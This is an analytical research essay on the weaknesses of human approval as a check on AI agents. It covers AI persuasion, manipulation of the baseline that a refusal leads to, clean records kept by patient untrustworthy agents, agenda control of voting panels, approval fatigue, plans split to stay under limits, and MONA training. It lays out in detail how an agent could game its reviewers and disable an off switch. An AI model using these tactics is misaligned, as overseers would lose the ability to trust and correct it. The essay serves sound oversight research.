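| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the comparison group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

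Volume seems to explain most of the lead. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it lost its lead over the debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

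The people in these experiments were in a different position from a trained reviewer reading a work plan. They were strangers to the persuader, had no professional duty to get the answer right, and were giving opinions on policy or donating small sums to charity. A purchasing manager can look up an invoice, ask a colleague or postpone the decision. The AI systems were also instructed to persuade, so the results are evidence of ability, not evidence that an agent would try this on its reviewer. And a shift of a few points on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of wrongful approvals. It would matter mainly for proposals the reviewer was already close to approving.

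Expertise may offer less protection than one would hope, though. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants who knew more weren't necessarily trained to check claims about the issue. The effects had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about political opinions but much less so about approvals, because the manager decides on Monday and the orders go out the same day. The experiments also didn't test what happens when the same persuader returns every week to someone who has come to rely on it.

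The finding about volume probably carries over best to reviewers, since one who has an hour to read forty pages of accurate-looking claims is in a similar position to the participants. Studies of people judging an AI system's work are closer to the reviewer's task. Lang and colleagues cite two from 2024, one led by Carson Denison and the other by Jiaxin Wen, as detailed evidence that training on human feedback can produce deceptive behaviour when evaluators see only part of what happened or have little time.

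## Choosing steps that make later approval more likely

Perfect evidence would not fully protect the purchasing manager. Each step the agent carries out changes the company a little, and she judges the next proposal in light of those changes. She can know everything about a proposal and still approve something she would have refused a month earlier, because refusing would now have worse consequences or because she trusts the agent more. If she shares the decision with colleagues, the order of the agent's proposals can also affect what they approve.

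### Making refusal worse

A reviewer compares a proposal with a baseline, usually what will happen if she refuses. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how much this comparison can help the person who writes the proposals. They studied communities where voters decide on a spending plan, such as a school budget. The official who drafts the plan, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible. The voters know exactly what they are voting on, but they can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level the law has already set.

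The same reasoning works with a single reviewer. Suppose the manager thinks the favoured supplier should get 50% of the company's purchases and dislikes deviations in either direction equally. The agent wants the highest share possible. If refusing would leave the share at 30%, which is 20 points too low, she will accept anything up to 70%, which is 20 points too high. If refusing would leave the supplier with nothing, she will accept up to 100%. For any baseline *b* below 50, the highest percentage she will accept is 100 − *b*.

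| Share if she refuses | Highest share she accepts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% |

An agent that wants to buy more from a supplier can gain by first letting that supplier's contract lapse. That week, the agent seems to be acting against its own preference. A week later, the manager has to choose between buying everything from the supplier and buying nothing, and she approves an arrangement 50 points from her ideal. With the old contract in place, she would have refused anything more than 20 points away. She judged this proposal correctly. If she made a mistake, it was approving an earlier list that left out the renewal.

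Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter can't influence the baseline. An agent that acts between reviews often can, and one of their examples suggests what might follow. A highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, and building it means demolishing the old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay to replace it. Yet on a standard cost-benefit analysis, as long as the new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a replacement so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. A department that had neglected repairs for ten years would therefore find its budget easier to pass, even if it had neglected them for another reason.

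Romer and Rosenthal also concluded that voters can be better off when an official may raise some taxes without asking them, because a guaranteed budget removes the threat of having no service at all. For the same reason, they thought that zero-base budgeting, in which a programme's funding starts from nothing at each review, might strengthen agencies whose programmes legislators could not bear to lose. The Monday rule works much like zero-base budgeting, because all permission lapses each week. If the manager refuses the list, no orders go out. This does little harm if the agent is doing a one-off task, but a manager whose factories will run out of parts on Wednesday may have to approve a list she dislikes.

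Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal later tested this theory in Oregon, where school districts had to win voters' approval for spending above a legal baseline. The baseline depended on what each district had spent in 1916, and for many it was zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" raised it to at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. *The twilight of the setter?* found that this "sharply limited" officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a return to the baseline. Two of the three researchers had devised the theory, and school elections differ greatly from reviews of AI agents. But the result comes from real budgets and gives some support to fixing baselines in advance as a remedy.

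The agent's power also depends on the manager having no other way to get a list. If she can write her own in an hour, or get one from a second agent, she can refuse and hold out for something near 50%. This protection may weaken even if the agent isn't scheming. After two years of approving the agent's lists, she may no longer know which supplier to call.

### A record of good behaviour

An agent can also make approval more likely by behaving well. Suppose the manager is 90% confident that her agent is trustworthy, and thinks an untrustworthy one would visibly misbehave in 10% of steps. Such an agent would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through 20 steps without a visible lapse. By Bayes's rule, her confidence after 20 clean steps should be

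0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.987.

This is correct if untrustworthy agents are careless. But an untrustworthy agent might take only clean steps until it reached one that mattered. She would then see the same 20 clean steps that a trustworthy agent would produce, so her confidence should still be 90%.

She probably won't know which kind of untrustworthy agent to expect. The middle row of this table assumes half are careless and half are patient.

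| How untrustworthy agents behave | Confidence after 20 clean steps | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All misbehave visibly in 10% of steps | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| Half do so and half wait | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| All wait | 90% | 90% |

If she allows for both careless and patient untrustworthy agents, her confidence can't rise above 94.7% however long the record grows, because clean weeks only rule out the careless ones. This matters if, for example, she lets the agent sign a year-long contract once she is 95% confident in it. The agent would never qualify, whereas it would qualify after eight clean weeks if she assumed that every untrustworthy agent was careless.

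Her estimate also depends on how many lapses she would see. If the agent's reports concealed half of them, she should use 5% instead of 10%, and 20 clean steps would raise her confidence to only 96.2%.

Waiting makes sense only for an agent that cares about later steps. An agent that gave no weight to the future would take whatever it could gain this week, so its clean record would be better evidence, provided it could gain something by misbehaving in ordinary weeks. This is an advantage of myopic reasoning, but myopic training may not produce such reasoning, and reviewers can't tell from a clean record whether it has.

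Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that organisations already know how to supervise people with hidden motives, and that similar methods will work for agents. One reader replied that requiring approval won't work if an AI system can win it, for example by very reliably producing high-quality plans. That is a good objection to relying on approval, but some of the article's methods don't depend on trust. An agent that can open only the files for its current task can't use its reputation to open others. But a good reputation also persuades people to grant more access.

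### When several reviewers vote

A panel that decides by majority vote has a different weakness from a single manager. Suppose three managers vote on how many suppliers the company should use. The options also differ in price, speed and quality, so no manager chooses based on the number of suppliers alone.

| Manager | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Four | One | Two | Three |
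| Omar | Two | Three | Four | One |
| Ruth | Three | Four | One | Two |

The company uses four suppliers and the agent wants it to use one. If the agent proposes that straight away, all three managers will vote against it. But Omar and Ruth would vote to go from four to three, Ines and Omar would then vote to go from three to two, and Ines and Ruth would vote to go from two to one. The agent can therefore win a majority for each step by proposing one cut at a time, even though every manager would rather have four suppliers than one.

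The rankings come from an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023). In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey showed that such cycles are normal when options vary along two or more dimensions, such as price and delivery time. Someone who controls the order of proposals can then almost always lead a majority from any starting point to any outcome. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he proved a similar result under weak assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in an option makes only a tiny difference to how much someone likes it, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. Under these conditions, as McKelvey points out, a sequence of votes can reach even an outcome that everyone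 likes less than some alternative. A panel of three copies of one AI model with identical preferences would not meet the second condition and would vote like a single reviewer.

The theorem shows that a path exists, but not that anyone will find or follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move votes towards the centre of the voters' views than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. A capable agent might search through implausible agendas too, but it would need to know the panel's preferences quite well.

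McKelvey's 1976 result also assumes that voters treat each vote as the last. Ali and colleagues asked whether looking ahead would protect them. Their model has a fixed number of votes, and only the arrangement in place after the final one counts. The setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result, and neither the setter nor the voters can commit in advance to what they will do.

Suppose the managers have three votes, and work backwards from the last one. If the company still has four suppliers at that point, the agent will propose three and win. From three it will win a vote for two, and from two a vote for one. The first vote is on going from four to three. The two remaining votes will then take the company down to one supplier if the proposal passes and to two if it fails, so the managers are choosing between one supplier and two. Ines and Ruth prefer one, so they vote for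 the proposal, even though Ines likes three suppliers least of all. Everyone would rather end with four than with one, but they can't hold out for four, because Omar and Ruth would accept three at the last vote and the others know this.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of voting, the setter always gets its favourite outcome if and only if the situation is *manipulable*, meaning that for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. If the list of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the setter needs at most one fewer round than there are options. In a standard model where people prefer options closer to their own ideal, the condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions, even if the voters largely agree and the setter's ideal is far from theirs. With one dimension, the setter can't win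 a majority for moving away from the middle voter's ideal.

Limiting an agent to short plans doesn't prevent it from choosing steps that make later approval more likely. An agenda setter can succeed by proposing, at each vote, the option it likes most among those a majority prefers to the present arrangement, as if that vote were the last. A purchasing agent that wanted fewer suppliers and planned only a week at a time would do this.

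The deadline in the model matters. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlimited reconsideration severely constrains the setter, so their result suits a decision about next year's contracts better than weekly orders with no end date. A veto can also matter. If Ines had one, the company would keep four suppliers, because that is her favourite arrangement.

Coding agents already make new proposals after a refusal, though not necessarily to a panel. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another approach when a user denies permission. One interviewee who had refused several requests could not tell whether the agent's next approach respected the limit they had tried to set.

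An agent can't lead a single reviewer with consistent preferences around a cycle. If she prefers three suppliers to four, two to three, and one to two, then she also prefers one to four, so approving all three changes leaves her with an outcome she likes better than the original. She is still vulnerable to a worsening baseline. She may also find it hard to stay consistent over fifty weekly reviews, and if she thinks mostly about price one week and reliability the next, she behaves rather like a panel. A rota of reviewers creates the same problem. If Omar reviewed the first proposal, Ines the second and Ruth the third, each would approve a change they liked, and the company would again go from four suppliers to one.

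### Approving out of habit

Unlike the reviewers in these models, real reviewers get tired and bored, so repeated requests can make them easier to persuade, even if the agent doesn't intend this.

Psychologists describe two ways one approval can lead to another. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or feels responsible for it. The *foot-in-the-door effect* means that people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Either could affect a manager who approved a supplier's first small orders and now has to decide on a big contract. An agent that started with small proposals to be cautious could trigger both effects in its reviewers. However, the recent evidence from people who supervise AI agents mostly concerns habit.

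Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone proves little because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request partway through each session. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

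The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had little at stake throughout. However, people who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

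Reviewers may also develop a habit of approving over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

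Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust does. But they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four main agents received updates during the study. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

Experience can also change how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes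 oversight as changing form instead of disappearing. Stepping in later may be fine for code that a user can easily restore, but it suits purchasing less well because an order can't always be recalled once it has gone out.

Some users switch to automatic approval because they can't make sense of the requests. The Understanding AI writer often didn't understand what Claude Code wanted to do or why, grew annoyed at being asked, and began giving it blanket permission for many common commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative requests to 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that developers should not read repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

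Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved about 40% of those seven. Another group first chose whether the agent should always, never or only with permission do things like spending money. They received about 11 approval requests instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, mostly by choosing to have the agent ask and then approving the action. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

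The kind of request a reviewer judges may matter as much as how often she judges one. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but according to Anthropic they reject 39% of the plans it submits. Greater attention may not explain the whole gap, because a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Still, the gap suggests that making plans very short can weaken review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that sending her more actions can make oversight less safe, though this result doesn't come from studies of people. If the purchasing manager's agent had to return every working hour instead of every Monday, she would face about forty approvals a week, and she might read each one less carefully than she now reads the weekly plan.

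## Splitting a plan into pieces that each look harmless

Even a manager who reads every request carefully could miss a plan spread across many of them. An agent can divide a plan she would refuse into steps she has no reason to refuse, and the harm can then build up in two ways.

In *accumulation*, each step does a little harm and the harm adds up. Suppose the manager refuses any step that would do more than 1 unit of harm. Ten steps that each do 0.5 units would all pass, and together they would do 5 units. The small orders that move to the favoured supplier week by week are an example.

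In *combination*, the pieces do harm only once all of them are in place. Suppose the agent proposes, some months apart, redesigning a product around an improved fitting that only two suppliers make, dropping one of those suppliers for late deliveries, and selling an idle machine that could have made the fitting in-house. Any two of these changes would leave the company with an alternative, but after all three it can't make the product without the favoured supplier. Unlike the small orders, this plan fits the definition of multi-step reward hacking well.

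Researchers have studied a similar problem in which people split a harmful request to an AI model into parts that each look harmless, but in that case the model is in the reviewer's position.

### What memory buys

Suppose the manager judges each proposal without considering earlier ones. If she would approve each of the three pieces on its own, she will also approve all three in sequence. She could block the combination only by always refusing one of the pieces, such as the sale of an idle machine, but then she would refuse many harmless sales to prevent one harmful one.

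She could keep harm from accumulating by lowering her limit for each step. To keep the total over ten steps to 1, she would have to refuse anything above 0.1, and over 52 weekly steps anything above about 0.02. Few useful orders would meet limits that low. Shorter plans let more harm accumulate over the same period unless she also lowers the limit. If the agent returns every hour of a 40-hour week instead of every Monday and the limit stays at 1 per step, the most harm she could approve in a week rises from 1 to 40.

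Remembering earlier steps solves much of the problem of accumulating harm, and it takes little effort because the reviewer only needs a running total. But she has to know what to add up. A manager who tracks only total spending, for example, won't see the company's growing dependence on one supplier unless she also tracks each supplier's share. The total also has to go back far enough, because a limit over a rolling window restricts how fast harm accumulates but not how much. If she allows 1 unit of harm over any four weeks, an agent that does 0.25 units every week never exceeds the limit but does 13 units in a year.

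Combinations of steps are harder to catch. A reviewer who considers the last *k* steps, including the current one, can catch only combinations that fit within those *k* steps. If she looks back ten weeks and the three pieces arrive twenty weeks apart, she never sees two of them together. If she looks back over everything, then after 200 approved steps she has 1,313,400 possible triples to consider, nearly all of them innocent. A check that wrongly flagged one innocent triple in 10,000 would produce about 131 false alarms.

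She can spread this work out, because each new step only requires checking the triples that include it. At the 200th step there are 19,701 of those, which would produce about two false alarms that week, and a careful manager could cope with that. But she doesn't know how many pieces a harmful plan would have. If she also checks groups of four, the 200th step belongs to 1,293,699 of them, which adds about 129 false alarms that week. An AI reviewer could run the checks quickly, but someone would still have to decide which alarms were real.

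Looking at the company's present state is more promising than searching its history. When the agent proposes selling the machine, the manager can ask where the fittings would come from afterwards. She will find that only one source would be left, even if she has forgotten who proposed the redesign. This works only if she thinks to ask and the last piece of the plan comes to her for approval. If the machine broke down instead, the company would be just as dependent on that source, but she would have had no proposal to refuse. By then it might also be too late to reverse the earlier steps.

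### The same gap in penalties for side effects

AI researchers have run into a version of this problem while trying to stop agents from causing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, which becomes

r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the resulting situation is from some baseline, and β sets how much this matters. Their preferred measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to get to other situations, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every situation with an intact vase unreachable, so it is costly.

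Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a broader measure called *attainable utility*. They give the agent a set of extra goals and compare how well it could achieve each one after acting with how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

where Qᵢ is the best total reward available for extra goal i, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. They then scale the result so that the size of the extra rewards doesn't matter. The goals need not resemble what the designers want. In their tests, as few as five randomly generated ones could make an agent avoid side effects.

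Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines how they count accumulated effects. The next table applies each baseline to the ten steps of 0.5, assuming that nothing else changes and that a reviewer refuses any measured change above 1.

| Baseline | Measured change at step 10 if nobody intervenes | First refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 5 | Step 3 |
| What would have happened had the agent never acted | 5 | Step 3 |
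| What would happen if the agent did nothing at this step | 0.5 | Never |

The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, is the one that lets changes accumulate undetected, because each approved change becomes part of the next comparison. Both papers still recommend it over baselines that start from an earlier point, because those create bad incentives of their own.

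Measuring from the starting state penalises an agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have eaten it and that change is irreversible. A purchasing agent measured against January's list of suppliers would have a reason to stop its manager from dropping one, too.

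Measuring the agent's effects against what would have happened if it had never acted avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and the agent received a penalty for it at every step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

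In the example of ten steps, an agent measured from the starting state is penalized 0.5 after the first step, 1 after the second, and so on, for a total of 27.5, even though it has done only 5 units of harm. With stepwise inaction the penalty is 0.5 each time, for a total of 5, so all the accumulated harm is counted once. But a reviewer who approves or refuses one proposal at a time is likely to turn the measure into a limit for each step, and ten steps that each fall under the limit will all be approved. Penalizing harm doesn't necessarily prevent it either, because an agent that gains enough from each step will take all ten despite the penalties.

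A longer memory does not always lead to offsetting. When Krakovna and colleagues penalised only irreversible losses of reachability, their agent left the vase off the belt, even when they compared the results with what would have happened if it had never acted. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so there was no penalty to offset. This version did about as well across their tests as the best stepwise ones. It would be harder to use in a company, where after two years nobody could say with much confidence what would have happened without the agent.

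A penalty can also miss accumulated damage, depending on how it measures change. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After breaking the first vase, the agent gets no further penalty for breaking the other ninety-nine.

Stepwise inaction also has a problem with delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. Suppose its only extra goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately preserves 250 points of future reward. Doing nothing preserves 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. The basic version of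 their agent failed a test of this kind.

The proposed remedy is to compare a future in which the agent takes the current step and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing at all. The manager could do the same by asking what would happen if she approved this proposal and nothing after it. That would expose a contract that will lapse on Thursday, but not a harmful combination of proposals, because the first two pieces do harm only if the agent acts again.

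"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in it looks harmless by comparison. Similarly, if a manager's factories stop when she refuses a list, approving a bad list can look harmless.

Later work has made such penalties easier to set but has not removed the difficulty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength during use to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could help when someone can recognise an undesirable outcome as it happens, but no single small order to the favoured supplier would count as one.

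### Environmental law and divided projects

Deliberate splitting is more familiar in law than in AI research, because project developers have had decades to look for ways to stay under legal thresholds. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of actions they take or approve. A full assessment is slow and expensive, so it is tempting to present one large project as several small ones.

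Federal regulations therefore required agencies to consider *connected actions* together. Actions were connected if one would automatically trigger another, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both depended on a larger project for their justification. Courts often asked whether a project had *independent utility*, meaning that it would be worth carrying out even if the others never happened. A forest road that makes sense only if loggers will use it has no independent utility, so an agency should assess the road and the logging together. This test resembles a requirement that every proposal from an AI agent be worthwhile on its own.

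This works well against pieces that are useless apart. It does little against accumulation, because each small order supplies parts that the factories need. Combinations can also pass if each piece has its own justification, for example if the new fitting is better, the dropped supplier was late and the machine was idle. For most of the time since 1978, the regulations covered some of this gap by also requiring agencies to consider cumulative effects.

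The Council on Environmental Quality's interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), withdrew the regulations effective 11 April 2025, and a final rule confirmed this without changes in January 2026. Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*. Many of these procedures are nonbinding guidance, which makes them more likely to change with the administration, according to the law firm Venable (2026). How strictly an agency must apply either test therefore depends on its own procedures and on older court decisions, some of which relied on the withdrawn regulations.

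The Supreme Court has also narrowed what agencies must consider. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it ruled 8–0 on 29 May 2025 for a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the board for leaving out the effects of projects that would supply the railway or receive its freight. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency need not analyse such effects if the projects are separate in time or space or outside its control. Courts must also give agencies substantial deference when reviewing these assessments.

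The decision doesn't make it acceptable for a developer to divide one project to avoid scrutiny, because the case wasn't about that. But deference probably makes it harder to challenge an agency that draws a project's boundaries too narrowly. The Court also relied partly on NEPA's reference to "the proposed action", according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. Splitting a plan works by keeping the reviewer's attention on the proposed action instead of the whole plan.

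The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a different approach in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (case C-392/96, 1999). An EU directive required any project likely to have significant effects on the environment to be assessed before approval. Ireland had exempted several kinds of project below a fixed size, such as peat extraction under 50 hectares and land reclamation under 100.

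The European Commission's examples included the Burren, an area of limestone pavement rich in rare plants and archaeological remains. A survey had found 59 new reclamation sites there, covering 256 hectares in total. The sites averaged about 4 hectares each, far below the threshold, and none of the land clearance had led to an assessment. Ireland replied that the total was small compared with the Burren's 30,000 hectares. The Commission also described a bog where peat extraction began below the threshold in 1994 and had spread beyond 50 hectares by 1996, when someone first asked whether it needed an assessment.

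Ireland's rule on planting forests already added a new planting to any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years, and required an assessment if the total passed 70 hectares. But several developers could plant next to one another and each stay below the limit. A company that tracks approvals separately for each AI agent would leave the same gap if it used several agents. Recording what happens to each supplier, whichever agent placed the order, would close that gap.

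Ireland argued that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The European Court of Justice held that this proof was unnecessary, because the fault lay in the wording of the rules. Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds without ensuring that developers could not escape them by splitting projects. Someone designing a review procedure for an AI agent can apply the same standard before the agent acts, by calculating the most harm it could do while keeping every step within the limits. For the four-week window described earlier, that maximum is 13 a year.

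A test based on combined effects also catches harm that nobody planned. Nothing in the Burren figures suggests that the landowners were acting together. Such a test can be expensive, though. Ireland warned that assessing very small areas of bog would cost so much, compared with the likely return, that all extraction would stop. The Court suggested setting different thresholds for different kinds of projects and locations rather than assessing everything, since even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. A manager could similarly examine small orders more closely when they can't be reversed or when they go to a supplier that already has a large share.

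### Cash deposits and the test of purpose

US law on cash reporting uses both an automatic threshold and a rule about motive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and the cash paid in or withdrawn totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Someone who deposits $9,000 a day for ten days never exceeds the daily threshold. The window is longer for a trade or business that receives cash, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required to report related payments once they exceeded $10,000 within twelve months.

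In 1986, Congress made it a crime to break up, or "structure", transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report (31 U.S.C. § 5324, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). The ten deposits are therefore legal if a shopkeeper is banking each day's takings and illegal if she is dividing $90,000 to avoid a report, even though the bank's records might look the same. The test has no fixed time window, so waiting longer between deposits doesn't make structuring lawful.

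Courts and Congress then had to settle what a prosecutor must prove. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the majority observed that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious" and required proof that the defendant knew it was illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not gathered evidence of that knowledge, and Congress removed the requirement later the same year. Since then it has been enough to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

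That made prosecution easier, but it also reached people whose money was legal. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), from the inspector general for the US tax authority, found that enforcement fell mainly on these people. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such seizures, quotes the inspector general's figure in *Treasury Inspector General* (2017) as 91% of 278 sampled investigations in which the source of the money could be determined. In about a third of cases, people had given reasons such as insurance requirements or personal safety, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that the inspector general found no evidence that investigators had tried to verify them.

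A test of purpose suits AI agents even less well in one respect. If training has left the purchasing agent with a habit of choosing one supplier, it may not be trying to evade anything, but the company will still become just as dependent on that supplier. An agent that is trying to evade review may give a plausible reason for each order, and the reason may even be true.

Unlike prosecutors, developers can run the same agent again under different rules. Suppose the manager looks closely only at orders above £5,000 and the agent places many at £4,900. In a test, the developer could lower the limit to £3,000 and see whether the orders shrink to £2,900. If they do, the agent is responding to the limit rather than to what the factories need. OpenAI and Apollo Research used similar logic in their study of reward-seeking when they changed what models believed about their graders. But an agent that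 recognised the test could behave differently, and the test would not detect a plan that didn't depend on the limit.

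## Training an agent on the approval of one step at a time

A developer may be able to catch an agent that is already working round its reviewer by changing a limit and seeing whether the agent's orders shrink. The developer can also try to train the agent so that setting up later approvals never increases its reward. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a training method with this aim, *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), for cases where people can't tell when an agent is misbehaving. It combines myopic training with a reward that includes a reviewer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that help a month later, as long as the reviewer can see beforehand why they would.

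### What each kind of training rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy picks the action that gives the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where i is the number of the current step, sᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the policy takes in it, and r is the reward. E means the average over everything that might happen next, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the sum runs to the last step, T. MONA drops the whole bracket and splits the reward for the current step into two parts:

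rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, is for what the step itself achieves. The approval reward, rᴬ, is the reviewer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for later steps. Reviewers can spend weeks on this estimate and ask the agent to explain itself, but they must not base it on what happens after the step.

Suppose the purchasing agent has two weeks left and must decide whether to renew the second supplier's contract. The renewal fee lowers this week's reward by 1. The manager likes having a second supplier, so she gives 3 points of approval to a list with the renewal and none to a list without it. If the contract lapses, she will have to approve nearly anything next week, and the agent will earn 10 points then instead of 6. Both kinds of training use the same rewards, and γ is 1.

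| This week's choice | Instantaneous reward | Approval | Next week's reward | Score in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Let it lapse | 6 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours letting the contract lapse, whereas MONA favours renewing it. This works even if the manager doesn't suspect a plan, as long as she prefers the list with the renewal by enough to outweigh the fee. If she saw no difference and gave both lists 3 points, letting the contract lapse would score higher under MONA too, by 9 to 8. The agent would then be learning to save the fee rather than to leave her without a choice, but the factory would still end up with one supplier.

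Ordinary training goes wrong here even though the manager rewards each step separately. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said on the AXRP podcast that "process supervision" has increasingly come to mean rewarding individual steps and then adding up those rewards in training. MONA also stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Lindner considers the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to be roughly MONA already, because it typically reinforces one response at a time. MONA differs most from ordinary training for agents that work through long tasks.

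### The theorem and the incentive it leaves

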